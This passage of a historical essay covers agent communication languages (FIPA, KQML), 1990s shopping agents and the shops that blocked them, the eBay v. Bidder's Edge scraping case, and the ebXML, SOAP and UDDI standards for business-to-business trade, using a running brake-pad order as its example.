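`I_i` means that *i* intends something, and `Done` means that an act has taken place, with φ true just before it. The buyer's agent informs the seller's agent that it intends the seller to ship the pads once the agreed condition holds. This definition makes acceptance a report about the buyer's state of mind, with no promise to pay, whereas in business an acceptance creates duties for both sides.

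### Who can check what a program believes?

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, criticized this approach in 1998. He argued that a standard is useful only if, when an exchange fails, people can find out which program broke the standard. FIPA's definitions depend on the beliefs and intentions inside a program, so someone who sees only the messages cannot tell whether the sender complied.

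Singh argued that access to the code would not settle the matter either. Suppose an agent sends the message that it is raining. One rule might be that it believes this only if the word "raining" is stored in a part of its memory labelled "beliefs". But most useful programs have no such part, and two programs with identical lists of beliefs might still behave differently. Without some rule of this kind, anybody can claim anything about a program's beliefs, and a programmer could make an agent compliant by adding a comment to the code saying that it is.

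Singh also objected that FIPA's language required agents to be sincere, which suited Arcol's original purpose of helping a human user but not a negotiation between firms. He objected too that the rule for `inform` would forbid a common step in closing a deal. After agreeing on 11.90 dollars, the wholesaler's agent could not send a last message repeating the price, because it would already believe that the manufacturer's agent knew it.

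As an alternative, Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Agents would join a "society" in a role, such as buyer or seller, that came with obligations. A seller might have to answer requests for a price, quote the same price to everyone within a given period, and honour a quote if the buyer replies in time. A buyer might have to make sure its cheque clears. An outsider could test compliance from the messages alone, so firms could keep their code secret.

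In the brake-pad case, proposing 11.90 dollars would commit the manufacturer to sell at that price if the wholesaler accepts, and accepting would commit the wholesaler to pay. Both commitments would be on record, though the record would not show whether the boxes contained the right pads, and somebody would still have to enforce the commitments. But a court or an arbitrator could use such a record, and could do little with a dispute about what a program had intended.

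Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, turned the complaint into the precise problem of determining whether a program follows a language's formal definition whenever it uses the language. If `inform` requires the sender to believe φ, that requirement is a specification, and computer scientists have methods for proving that a program meets a specification. But nobody knew how to attribute the kind of beliefs FIPA described to an arbitrary program.

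To solve this, Wooldridge replaced belief with knowledge, in a technical sense taken from the theory of distributed computing. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system that the agent cannot tell apart from the present one. Two states look the same to an agent if its memory and its position in its own code are the same in both. This makes an agent's knowledge a mathematically provable fact about its program.

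Wooldridge's example is an eight-line program. It sets a counter to 5, promises not to report that the counter is above 6 until it reaches 7, adds 1 repeatedly, and sends the report as soon as the counter passes 6. One can prove from the code that the report is true whenever the program sends it and that the program keeps its promise.

The method is less help to a wholesaler, because the proof needs the manufacturer's code, which the manufacturer has no reason to hand over. Also, an agent can know something in this sense only if it is true, and a stock database may be wrong. If the memory of the manufacturer's agent lists 600 sets of pads but someone has stolen half of them, the agent does not know that there are 600 sets, and it would break the rule by honestly reporting that number. Wooldridge offered the language as a proof of concept, not as a rival standard.

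Others changed how the definitions of messages used mental terms such as belief and intention. *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language* (Pitt and Mamdani, 1999) defined the meaning of messages through the protocols in which they occur, and used beliefs and intentions only to connect an agent's view of a message with its response. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues) later tied the meanings to one programming language designed for agents, in which beliefs are an explicit part of every program. This makes the definitions exact, but they apply only to agents written in that language.

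FIPA kept its definitions but claimed less for them. In its 2002 standard, it describes the formal model as a way to define what messages mean, not as a design for agents. An agent's goals or intentions may be only implicit in the ordinary instructions of a simple Java or database program. FIPA also admitted that it had not solved conformance testing and left it for further work.

The standard does not cover agents that might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, according to a footnote. Another note leaves haggling for a future extension, since a party's opening bid may not be its real limit. These are large omissions in a language for buying and selling. The call for proposals above, like FIPA's plum example, also reveals the buyer's top price to every bidder.

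### What programmers did with the standards

The argument about beliefs took up much of the research community's attention, but Labrou and colleagues thought it mattered less in practice than it seemed. The logics behind the definitions often had no efficient implementation, so programmers mostly relied on their own intuitive understanding of words like "inform" and "request". Labrou and Finin write that for most programmers, using KQML or FIPA's language came to mean writing and reading messages in the right format and sending them over the network. Small differences in how each group did this were a large part of why systems using the same language often failed to communicate.

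Labrou and colleagues were more worried about missing services. In 1999 a new agent had nowhere to register simply by sending a message, and every project had built its own arrangements for naming and finding agents. As of spring 1998, they had found no published, deployed system that used FIPA's language. A registry matters from the first day, whereas compliance becomes urgent only when agents of firms that do not trust each other start to trade, and the technology hardly reached that stage.

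The most ambitious trial was Agentcities, an EU-funded project that began in 2001. Universities and companies connected their FIPA platforms over the internet and ran agents that represented services in a city, such as restaurants, hotels and cinemas. Another agent could then combine these services, for instance to plan an evening out. Messages travelled between platforms that different teams had built, which KQML had rarely achieved. But the partners also had to agree on shared vocabularies for things such as prices, calendars and restaurant bookings before the agents could do anything useful with the messages.

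Complying with the FIPA standard was not enough for two agents to understand each other. The standard requires an agent to support only one of the library's 22 performatives, `not-understood`, and lets it use any content language and any ontology. Two compliant agents could therefore exchange correctly formed messages and reply to each other only that they had not understood. Every useful conversation depended on further agreements about content, much as an X12 link depends on the hub's implementation guide.

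JADE's more lasting uses were mainly in systems where one organisation controlled all the agents. Universities used it for teaching and for simulating factories and electricity grids, and Telecom Italia built software on it to run its own network. In such systems the same team chooses the ontology and writes the agents on both sides, so the agents don't have to decide whether to trust strangers.

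In 2005, FIPA became part of the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body that also publishes standards, according to the online notes *FIPA-ACL Specifications*. Its documents remained available, but no general market of FIPA agents developed.

### Explanations for the lack of adoption

Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025), in *Fetch.ai*, look back on why software made of interacting agents did not become a common way to write programs. They give four reasons:

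- People found it hard to state their preferences fully. A human travel assistant would know that a nine-hour stopover in Moscow is not worth a saving of 10 pounds on a trip from London to Delhi, but a program would have to be told this and countless similar things.
- Computers were poor at ordinary language, so people could not easily talk to their agents. Early users of Apple's assistant Siri soon met the limits of its scripted conversations.
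- Personal computers and handheld devices were too weak to run AI good enough to be useful.
- Agent platforms were academic tools that did not fit the way software developers worked, so developers ignored them.

Three of the five authors work for Fetch.ai, which sells an agent platform that the paper presents as easy for developers to use. The fourth reason therefore suits their commercial interests, though it agrees with what Labrou and colleagues observed in 1999. Wooldridge, who works at Oxford, had been involved in the earlier research for decades.

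These reasons better explain why personal assistants failed than why there was no automated trade between firms. The wholesaler's preferences fit in one line: 500 sets, 12.40 dollars, ten days. Its computer does not need to communicate in English, and comparing three bids takes almost no computing power. Only the complaint about tools clearly applies here. Language models may or may not ease the other difficulties, but the wholesaler's order did not depend on that.

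Another explanation is that FIPA's design did not suit the web. On the web, a browser sends a request, the server answers, and the exchange is over. In the contract net, the wholesaler's agent sends out five calls and may wait a day for the manufacturers to reply. FIPA messages can travel over HTTP, but each reply then arrives as a new request from the manufacturer. A customer of an online shop needed only a browser, but the wholesaler had to run a server that outsiders could reach, and company firewalls at the time typically blocked incoming connections.

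The mismatch extended to the format. Labrou and Finin noted that KQML predated the web and that both languages had developed far from mainstream internet technology. They recommended writing agent messages in XML, the web's general format for structured data, because programmers already had tools for it. They also wanted links in place of bare names such as `car-parts` in the call for proposals, because a program could follow a link to the definitions. Newer agent protocols, such as Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A, use ordinary web technology.

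The web explanation convincingly accounts for why developers chose other tools, and it overlaps with the fourth reason of Wooldridge and colleagues, but it explains less well why firms did not trade this way. EDI also involves delayed messages in both directions, and companies put up with its mailboxes, network charges and translation maps because a large customer required it. No such customer required FIPA. Labrou and colleagues believed that KQML systems failed to work together mainly because no research group gained anything from making them do so. A pad manufacturer that set up a FIPA platform in 2002 would probably have received no calls for proposals, and a wholesaler that searched the directories would have found hardly anyone selling brake pads.

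## Shopping agents of the 1990s and the shops that blocked them

FIPA's directories were of little use until sellers registered in them, but shopping agents did not need sellers to register. By 1995 shops were opening on the web, and a program could read their pages whether or not the shops had prepared for it.

### BargainFinder and Jango

Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder in 1995 to compare music CD prices. When a user entered an artist and an album, the program sent a search request to each of nine online music shops, just as a browser would, picked the price out of each page it received and listed the prices side by side. The user then followed a link to one of the shops to buy the CD. BargainFinder needed no ontology, because a programmer had written code for each shop to find the price on its pages.

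*Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, a survey by Guttman, Moukas and Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, reports that a third of the shops blocked all of BargainFinder's requests. These shops did not want to compete on price alone, and BargainFinder's users bypassed the other services on their sites. Blocking was easy because every request came from Andersen's computers. But about as many little-known shops as had blocked it asked Andersen to include them.

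Jango was harder to block. It came from Netbot, which the computer scientists Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld co-founded. Its technology could learn a new shop's layout by searching for products it already knew and finding where their names and prices appeared. The first version ran inside the user's browser, so each request looked like a visit from an ordinary customer. Jango could also start an order, according to the University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997).

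Excite, a large search site, bought Netbot in October 1997. By December, the columnist Tweney reported, Jango had become "Excite Shopping Search" and ran on Excite's own servers. Anyone with a browser could now use it without installing anything, but its requests again came from one company's addresses, so a shop could refuse them all. In 1998 Excite used the technology to add company news and sports scores to ordinary search results, according to InternetNews' *Excite to Mix Content With Results*. UW CoMotion's *NETbot* reports that @Home bought Excite in 1999 and that the merged company went bankrupt in 2001.

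### Kasbah: haggling along a curve

BargainFinder and Jango took a shop's price as given, but agents in Kasbah, a prototype from the MIT Media Laboratory, bargained over it. *Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) describes how a seller gave an agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent started at the desired price and lowered it to the minimum by the deadline, following a straight line or a quadratic or cubic curve. Buying agents raised their offers in the same way. In each round of about twenty seconds, the agents took turns making offers in random order.

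Chavez and Maes print the log of a sale of a playing card, the ace of spades. The seller's agent began at 100 and would reach 50 after 226 seconds. One buyer's agent began at 70 and would reach 110 after 286 seconds. Both moved in straight lines, so after *t* seconds their prices were:

```
seller:  100 − 50 × t / 226
buyer:    70 + 40 × t / 286
```

| Seconds | Seller asks | Buyer would pay | Result |
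|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 73 | No deal |
| 39 | 91 | 75 | No deal |
| 58 | 87 | 78 | No deal |
| 77 | 83 | 81 | No deal |
| 96 | 79 | 83 | Sold at 79 |

The two lines crossed after 83 seconds, at a price of about 82, but the agents did not contact each other again until second 96. The seller's agent went first and offered the card at 79, which the buyer's agent accepted. If the buyer's agent had gone first, it would have offered 83, and the seller's agent would have accepted. The order of turns was random, so chance decided which side gained the four-unit difference in price.

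The choice of curve mattered more. On a cubic curve, which falls slowly at first, the seller's price would have met the buyer's at about 89 after about 136 seconds. The seller would also have run a greater risk that the buyer found another ace in the meantime.

People who tried the prototype complained that agents took the first acceptable offer even when a better one was available. They also didn't want to choose pricing curves. Someone selling a house, by comparison, tells the estate agent that the sale is taking too long and leaves the pricing tactics to them.

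Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues describe a larger trial, held in October 1996, in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*. Over six hours, 171 people at a symposium traded nine kinds of goods, such as mugs and cameras, for toy money. Of 625 agents, 510 made a deal. That figure somewhat overstates the system's success, because the organisers added their own agents near the end to dispose of leftover goods. They also ran a desk that completed a deal if one side did not turn up. Some participants bought more than they could pay for, partly because each agent bargained without information about what its owner's other agents were spending.

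Early testers had been uneasy about handing a purchase to an agent they could not predict, so the team had made the agents simpler. Chavez and colleagues concluded that users' trust limited such agents more than the state of AI did. The next version, for the whole MIT campus, would have no desk to rescue failed deals, so the team planned a way for users to report people who broke a deal. *Kasbah@MIT* (Smith, 1998) describes the campus system. In both trials MIT wrote the agents and supplied the descriptions of the goods, so Kasbah never had to handle software written by outsiders.

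### Telescript: sending the program to the shop

General Magic, a Californian company whose partners included AT&T, Sony and Motorola, wanted agents to travel between computers. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) illustrates the advantage with the example of deleting old files on a distant server. A computer that sends its commands over the network exchanges two messages with the server to get the list of files and two more for each deletion, or 202 messages for 100 files. A program that moves to the server and deletes the files there needs only the one message that carries it. This reduction mattered on the slow telephone and wireless connections of the time.

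General Magic developed the language Telescript for such programs. When an agent reached the instruction `go`, it stopped, moved with its memory to another computer and resumed from the next line. The instruction `meet` then put it in contact with an agent based there, such as a shop's.

White gives the code for a shopping agent that travels to a warehouse and waits until a product's price falls to its client's limit. The warehouse cuts all its prices by 5% on the first of each month. If a set of brake pads cost $13.50 and the client's limit was $12.40, the agent would stay through the first cut, to $12.83, and leave after the second, to $12.19. The agent reserves a tenth of its allotted time and computation for the journey home, where it reports the price.

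Telescript also dealt with identity, which KQML and FIPA had mostly left to others. Every agent carried the name of the person or firm responsible for it. The network checked this name whenever the agent moved to computers run by another operator, and the agent could not hide or change it. A shop could compare this name with the one on a credit card. A permit limited an agent's lifetime and how much computation it could use.

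White conceded that the electronic marketplace for these agents did not exist yet. The only commercial service using Telescript was AT&T's PersonaLink, which opened in 1994 and attracted little business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996). In July 1996, AT&T announced that it would close the service on 30 August as part of its move from proprietary networks to the internet (AT&T, 1996). Subscribers could get an internet e-mail program and a web browser instead, according to General Magic (1996).

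Joining the web was much easier for a shop than joining a Telescript network, where it had to run General Magic's software and let other people's programs run on its computer. General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) claims that nobody else could write an interpreter for the language without infringing the company's copyright, though it promises licences on equal terms. A web shop could use free server software, and any browser could reach it. Faster and permanent connections later weakened the argument about saving messages too. AT&T may also have been only half committed, since it was backing five or six other online services, according to a complaint from the time in Elon University's archive. PersonaLink mainly handled messages, so its failure is weak evidence of whether shops would have welcomed travelling agents.

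### Why a shop might refuse a customer's agent

A music shop that pays for advertising, reviews and a well-known name has to recover the cost through slightly higher prices or extra sales. A customer who browses may trust the name and add a second CD to the order. In a price list, the shop is one row among nine, and the customer arrives having already chosen a single CD. This is a loss for an established shop and an opportunity for a cheap one that nobody has heard of, which explains why some shops blocked BargainFinder while others asked to join. (Retailers had much the same worry about LLM agents in 2025.)

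But shops could also respond by changing their prices. Greenwald and Kephart (1999), working at IBM, modeled this in *Shopbots and Pricebots* with five sellers and 1,000 buyers. In dollar terms, each item costs the seller 50 cents, and no buyer will pay more than one dollar. A quarter of the buyers pick a seller at random, while the rest use a shopbot, an agent that compares prices, and buy from the cheapest seller.

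Suppose the market sells 100 items. A seller that charges one dollar gets a fifth of the 25 random buyers, which is five sales and a profit of 2.50 dollars. The cheapest seller gets five random buyers plus all 75 shopbot users. Sellers therefore gain by undercutting each other until the price reaches about 53 cents, where 80 sales also earn a profit of 2.50 dollars. Below that, a seller does better by returning to one dollar. The others then raise their prices too, and the undercutting starts again, so no set of prices is stable.

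Greenwald and Kephart simulated several ways for a program to set prices:

| How all five sellers set prices | Average profit per seller, per 100 items sold in the market |
|---|---|
| Draw prices at random in the proportions that game theory recommends | $2.55 |
| Choose the best price on the assumption that the others' prices stay put | $5.15 |
| Move the price in one direction until profit falls, then reverse | $8.41 |
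| Always charge one dollar (the maximum for the group) | $10.00 |

Sellers in the third row know nothing about each other's prices, yet their prices drift towards the one dollar that a cartel would charge. This outcome is fragile, because a single seller of the second type earns much more than they do and sharply cuts their profits. The model also leaves out differences in service, which the shops that blocked BargainFinder wanted to be paid for. Still, it shows that shopbots need not eliminate profits, even when three quarters of buyers use them.

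Greenwald and Kephart expected trouble from the volume of requests instead. In their simulations, the seller that changed its prices fastest earned the most, so sellers would keep checking each other's prices. A program working for Amazon might ask a shopbot for a million book prices an hour, and the shopbot would pass that load on to Amazon's competitors. They suggested that shopbots charge for price information, and that shops might in turn charge the shopbots.

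### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

eBay was already arguing with another company about such charges. Bidder's Edge, a firm with 22 employees, let users search more than 100 auction sites at once, and about 69% of the items in its database came from eBay. The U.S. District Court, N.D. California's *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000) recounts the dispute. In April 1999 eBay allowed the firm to copy its listings for 90 days while they negotiated a licence. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to query its site only when a user searched for something. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually into its own database, which made searches faster and let it alert users to new bids.

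The talks failed, and Bidder's Edge stopped at eBay's request. It started again in November after learning that other auction search sites were listing eBay's items. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge switched to proxy servers, which pass on requests and hide their origin. Its co-founder had noted in 1997 that early agents such as BargainFinder checked each site's robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may do, and stopped if asked.

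Bidder's Edge sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. eBay estimated that this was up to 1.53% of all the requests it received, while Bidder's Edge estimated no more than 1.11%. eBay sued on nine grounds, and the court based its decision on one of them, trespass to chattels, an old legal wrong that means interfering with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers.

eBay compared the requests to an army of 100,000 robots sent into a competitor's store every day. The judge was not persuaded, because these robots would be fewer than two in every hundred customers, and the other customers would not see them. eBay could not link any breakdown to Bidder's Edge either. But the judge held that using even a small part of the servers without permission deprived eBay of that part. Other firms would also copy the practice if the court allowed it, and their combined load could seriously harm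 the site.

In May 2000 the court barred Bidder's Edge from copying eBay's listings with automated tools without written permission until the case went to trial. The firm could still collect them by hand. In a footnote the judge wrote that eBay's request seemed partly a tactic to strengthen its position in the licence talks.

Bidder's Edge then offered a separate search of eBay alone, with the results in their own window, according to E-Commerce Times' *Target of eBay Lawsuit Shutting Down*. The company appealed, but settled and closed in 2001 before a higher court could rule. *Feds End eBay Probe* (Cox, 2002) reports that the Justice Department had been investigating eBay's licensing of auction search sites and closed the case without action.

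California's Supreme Court narrowed the trespass theory in 2003, too late to help Bidder's Edge. Kourosh Hamidi had sent six e-mails criticising Intel's employment practices to about 35,000 of its employees, over the company's objections. The court found no trespass, by four votes to three (Samson, *Intel Corp. v. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi*). Under the ruling, an electronic message is a trespass only if it damages the computer system or impairs how it works. A load of 1.5% that slowed nothing down would hardly meet that test alone, though a shop could still argue that many such visitors together would. In 2022 a California appeals court applied the same rule to people accused of copying confidential files without permission. According to the law firm Severson, the claim failed because the copying had neither corrupted the files nor kept their owners from using them.

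### The services that survived

Price comparison itself did well. In January, the Los Angeles Times (1999) found a Pokémon cartridge for $29.99 at Toys R Us, and the shopping bot mySimon listed 11 other shops that sold it. By October the large shops were adopting the idea. Taylor argued in *Bot Till You Drop* (*Time*, 1999) that every shopping site needed a bargain-hunting agent, and gave Amazon as the example.

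The services that lasted mostly became a form of advertising. Shops sent them lists of products and prices and paid for each customer who clicked through. The advertising company ValueClick bought one of these services, PriceRunner, in 2004, and eBay bought another, Shopping.com, the next year. Google's price search was free to shops when it began in 2002. American shops had to pay for their listings from 2012, though free listings returned in 2020.

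Greenwald and Kephart had expected shops to sell their prices to the shopbots, but instead the shops paid to be listed. A shop could now decide which products to submit and stop paying if the customers were not worth the cost. Jango's ability to start an order did not become standard in these services. Users generally chose from the list themselves, then paid on the shop's own website, where the shop could show them other products.

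## ebXML and UDDI: open standards for trade over the web

Shopping agents could read web pages that already existed for human readers, but the obvious starting point for orders between firms was EDI. In September 1999, UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body behind EDIFACT, and OASIS, a consortium of mostly software companies that writes XML standards, began to rebuild EDI for the web. They called the project ebXML, for electronic business XML.

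The project's technical architecture (ebXML, 2001) describes an ideal in which companies of all sizes trade electronically without any prior agreement. Its designers said EDI had fallen short because only large companies could afford it and a dominant firm usually imposed its own approach on the rest. They did not expect XML alone to fix this. In XML a program labels each value with a tag, so the wholesaler's 500 sets might appear as `<Quantity unit="SET">500</Quantity>`. That is easier to read than X12's `500*ST`, but the designers called it naïve to think XML had made EDI obsolete, since agreeing on what messages mean is equally hard in any notation.

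Klaus-Dieter Naujok, an EDI specialist, chaired the project, and Robert Sutor of IBM was vice-chair. They gave themselves 18 months. In *The missing link* (IBM developerWorks, 2001), Naujok recalled two people from Sun Microsystems saying that a team that managed this would deserve the Nobel Prize. According to Naujok and Berwanger (2001) in *Global Commerce*, more than 120 companies and standards bodies joined at once, and the participants, by then over 1,000, ratified the result in Vienna in May 2001. At public demonstrations beforehand, dozens of companies had shown that their software could work together, and one had run the whole system from end to end. Naujok and Berwanger conceded that the demonstrations lacked the intensity of real business.

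### The brake-pad order in ebXML

To sell through ebXML, a brake pad manufacturer first writes a Collaboration-Protocol Profile (CPP). This is an XML file with the firm's name and contact details, the network protocols and security methods its computers support, its time-out and retry settings, and links to the business processes it will take part in. The manufacturer places the profile in an ebXML registry. The wholesaler's software searches the registry, finds the manufacturer and downloads the file.

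The wholesaler has a profile of its own, and software can compare the two and keep what they have in common. The result is a Collaboration-Protocol Agreement (CPA), which both firms store and load into their messaging software. With invented profiles, the comparison might look like this:

| Item | Manufacturer's profile | Wholesaler's profile | Joint agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business processes | Order goods, return goods | Order goods | Order goods |
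| Transport | HTTP or e-mail | HTTP | HTTP |
| Digital signature on orders | Required | Supported | Used |
| Attempts if no acknowledgement arrives | 3 | 5 | Left to negotiation |
| Time allowed to answer an order | 24 hours | 4 hours | Left to negotiation |

The wholesaler's software cannot handle returns, so that process drops out. If the pads do not fit, somebody will have to telephone.

This comparison was meant to replace much of the work that made each EDI link expensive, but it was among the least finished parts of the design. OASIS's *Collaboration-Protocol Profile and Agreement Specification Version 2.0* (2002) defines what the two files contain, but does not cover how to combine them or how to negotiate. An appendix offers suggestions, and according to a diagram the firms may do this step manually or automatically. A draft for automated negotiation was still at version 0.10 when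 OASIS's *Value of CPA negotiation* explained how it would work. A program copies every matching element into a new agreement and lists the rest as gaps to be negotiated. OASIS added standard algorithms for deriving an agreement only in a later revision, *Collaboration Protocol Profile and Agreement Version 3.0*.

Even a complete ebXML Collaboration Protocol Agreement (CPA) covers only the technical terms of a trade. The 2002 specification expressly excludes legal terms and describes the contents as "information technology terms and conditions". Two computers can therefore agree to use HTTP and sign their orders, but a purchase of brake pads still needs a contract covering the price, the thirty days for payment and liability for defects. Under EDI, the trading partner agreement covered both kinds of term in one paper document, whereas ebXML moved only the technical terms into a file.

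The CPA refers to a process specification, which fixes the order of messages. It divides a deal into transactions, each consisting of a request and at most one response. A shortened version for the brake pads could read:

```
<BinaryCollaboration name="Order goods">
  <InitiatingRole name="Buyer"/>
  <RespondingRole name="Seller"/>
  <Start toBusinessState="Place order"/>
  <Transition fromBusinessState="Place order"
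              toBusinessState="Notify shipment"/>
  <Success fromBusinessState="Notify shipment"/>
</BinaryCollaboration>
```

In "Place order" the buyer sends a purchase order and the seller answers it. "Notify shipment" can only come after that, so the buyer's software can reject a shipping notice that arrives before any order. FIPA's interaction protocols set the order of messages in a similar way, and ebXML's modelling method drew directly on Open-edi and its published scripts for common kinds of deal. ebXML's business scenarios were meant to be stored in the registry, where a firm could choose one to reuse.

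The last part, the messaging service, carries each document in an envelope that can hold any kind of content, including an ordinary X12 purchase order, so a firm could keep its EDI documents and change only how it sent them. The service also guards against lost and repeated messages. If the wholesaler's order arrives but the acknowledgement gets lost, the wholesaler's software sends the order again with the same message number. The manufacturer's software detects the duplicate number, so the manufacturer ships 500 sets instead of 1,000.

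Software could do a good deal of this, but not the parts in the right-hand column:

| Step | Work for software | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a profile | Produce the file and register it | Choose the processes and the terms to offer |
| Find a supplier | Search the registry | Judge whether a stranger will deliver |
| Form the agreement | Match the profiles and list the gaps | Settle the gaps, and write a contract with lawyers |
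| Fix the message order | Enforce the sequence and deadlines | Design the process and get an industry to accept it |
| Connect the firm's own systems | Configure the messaging software | Map each document to stock and accounts |
| Exchange orders | Send, sign, acknowledge and repeat | Deal with crushed boxes and unpaid bills |

### The missing vocabulary

The Vienna meeting approved the architecture, registry, messaging, process and profile specifications, but the work on "core components" had only the status of technical reports, according to Cover Pages' *Final ebXML Specifications Approved in Vienna* (2001). Core components were to be reusable definitions of things that appear in most business documents, such as an address, a quantity or a price. They were meant to meet the need for agreed meanings, one of the eight needs on the brake-pad list.

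The core components specification took three more years and is dated 2004 in Naujok's *Global Blueprint for Interoperability at the Business Layer* (2004), a talk to Asian and Pacific governments. Even then, according to Cover Pages' *Electronic Business XML Initiative (ebXML)*, the specification offered only a method for building a common vocabulary, which industries still had to apply. Naujok listed general acceptance of a shared library among the things still missing. A parts wholesaler that took up ebXML in 2001 got a modern way to package messages but had to agree with each manufacturer on their contents.

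Many firms probably did not get that far. According to Naujok's slides, by 2004 people generally saw ebXML as too complex, too technical, not written in plain English, and lacking guidance on how to implement it. Naujok chaired the project, so he was unlikely to be biased against it, though by then he was promoting a successor to ebXML.

### SOAP, WSDL and the split

While the ebXML teams were meeting, Microsoft and IBM were building something smaller. SOAP, originally a Microsoft project with a few partners, is a format for wrapping an XML message so that one program can send it to another over the web. Programs that accept such messages became known as web services, and WSDL (Web Services Description Language) is used to describe them. If the pad manufacturer had a service that took a part number and returned a price, its WSDL file would list that operation, the data going in and out, and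 the web address. A programming tool could read the file and write most of the code for calling the service.

Microsoft and IBM began to cooperate in April 2000, when they learned that they were developing similar products, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft, IBM Hash Out Web Services Specification*. By October they had published WSDL together, Helm (2000) reported in *The Web Service Description Language*. They then added specifications such as WS-Security and WS-ReliableMessaging, each for one problem that came up when firms used SOAP for serious work. These did much the same things as parts of ebXML, but a firm could adopt them one at a time.

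Setting up a SOAP service took much less work than setting up an ebXML link. The WSDL file described only the seller's side, and the buyer's programmer adapted to it. The file did not specify whether a shipping notice must follow an order, or what each party must do when the order was late. A programmer who needed a price from a known supplier that week could do without those rules.

David Webber, who had worked on ebXML's architecture, described the split in a mailing-list message, *ebXML and Web Services* (Webber, 2003). By his account, the turning point came when Sutor, who represented IBM and was also ebXML's vice-chair, decided to launch UDDI, a registry for web services, separately from ebXML. Soon afterwards, IBM changed its status in the project from active to passive. Webber saw no technical reason for the split. He was a committed supporter of ebXML, so his view of IBM's motives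 calls for some caution, but the two efforts clearly overlapped, since ebXML had its own registry and its messaging service had adopted SOAP. The two camps could have shared more than they did. CIO's *The Battle for Web Services* describes IBM and Microsoft on one side and nearly everyone else on the other, with each side duplicating the other's work.

In August 2003 OASIS still listed Microsoft and IBM among the participants in its ebXML committees, but both companies put their own products and marketing behind web services, and buyers noticed. Analysts at the time were divided roughly as the vendors were. In InternetNews' *The Labyrinthine Nature of Web Services*, Jon Bosak of Sun asked why anyone should wait for a clumsy form of XML-based EDI from Microsoft and IBM when EDI experts had already produced a free and more coherent one. Daryl Plummer of the research firm Gartner replied that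 it was wrong to call web services proprietary, but agreed that ebXML was better prepared for EDI's kind of work.

The sponsors of ebXML had meanwhile agreed in Vienna to divide it between them. OASIS took the infrastructure (messaging, registry and profiles), and UN/CEFACT took business processes and core components. For the wholesaler, one organisation was therefore responsible for transmitting the order to the manufacturer and the other for defining a "set". In August 2003 they ended the joint work. UN/CEFACT (2003) announced its successful completion and a new programme that would move the organisation "closer to web services", while OASIS promised to keep developing its parts. Process specifications later moved to OASIS, where a committee issued the *ebXML Business Process Specification Schema Technical Specification v2.0.4* (2006) more than five years after the Vienna agreement.

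### Partial products and no reason to switch

In his sarcastically titled July 2002 newsletter *Why I Like ebXML*, the consultant David Chappell (2002) reported that as far as he knew nobody sold a complete implementation, and that nobody could be sure the parts fitted together until someone had tried to use them all. He liked ebXML because he expected its failure to discredit the practice of writing ambitious standards in large committees. His precedent was OSI, an effort to standardise computer networking that took more than a dozen years, cost many millions of dollars and produced almost nothing of value. He argued that it was better to develop standards the way SOAP had been developed, with two strong vendors agreeing on something simple, shipping it, and handing it to a standards body once it worked.

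This explanation has some merit, but X12 and EDIFACT also came out of committees, and firms have used them for decades. UDDI, the registry that IBM and Microsoft launched using the method Chappell recommended, did no better than ebXML at connecting firms that did not already know each other.

His complaint about products has more support. In December 2003, a reviewer of web service specifications knew of few, if any, production uses of the ebXML profile and agreement (*Annotated List of Specs Related to Web Services*). On the fifth anniversary of the Vienna vote, practitioners on a mailing list argued over ebXML's record. Goffin, who worked on standards for British insurers, said his firm had used ebXML for one project but had found too little ready-made software and enormous pressure to use the rival specifications. He added that many vendors claimed to support ebXML, but that their support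 was often incomplete or superficial. In *ebXML approval retrospective*, Webber replied to the pessimists by naming Oracle, IBM, Sun, SAP and others as sellers of products with ebXML support, and counted more than a dozen vendors that had completed interoperability tests. Both men may be right, since a product can pass a messaging test without supporting profiles, registries or joint agreements.

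Fulton Wilcox, another consultant in that discussion, judged the result by Naujok's own definition of success, which was to enable "anyone out of the blue to engage with anyone else anywhere else". Wilcox (2006), in *ebXML approval retrospective*, estimated that dialogues between machines had come about 1% of the way to that goal. Web services did little better. He guessed that firms used them in about 2% of the places where they would be an improvement, and thought most of the successes were inside single companies. These figures are his impressions rather than measurements, but they count against the simplest explanation for ebXML's failure, that it lost a contest with IBM and Microsoft. Those companies had the marketing, the tools and the developers, but computers at firms that did not know each other did not start trading over SOAP either.

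Wilcox blamed "General Inertia", the tendency to keep old systems because replacing them is expensive. The ebXML architects had predicted this in 2001, when they wrote that companies with large investments in EDI would not abandon them without good reason. If a hub already exchanged orders with 500 suppliers over X12, moving to ebXML meant new software and new tests for every supplier, only to exchange the same orders. A small supplier without EDI had more to gain, but it could not use ebXML until its customers did. In CRN's *U.S. Trails Other Nation of EBXML*, Ronald Schmelzer of the research firm ZapThink said that nobody wants to buy a large framework, because people buy solutions to the problem they have now.

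ebXML therefore made the most economic sense for the firms that needed it least. In the InternetNews article, Uttam Narsu of Giga Information Group expected the largest companies to adopt ebXML and almost everyone else to adopt web services. If he was right, a project meant to open EDI to small firms would have mainly given large firms a newer version of it.

### UDDI: a directory of every seller

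UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration) is the clearest test of whether machines could find suppliers by themselves, because it was public, free, open to anyone and backed by the industry's largest companies. IBM, Microsoft and Ariba, a maker of purchasing software, announced it on 6 September 2000 after six months of work. IT World Canada's *Coalition proposes standard to foster B2B commerce* counts 36 vendors and consultants in the coalition. According to Microsoft's *UDDI* (2000), the standard appeared "to hold the answer" to two questions: how a buyer would find all the sellers who could meet its needs once millions of companies offered services on the web, and how the two would then connect their systems.

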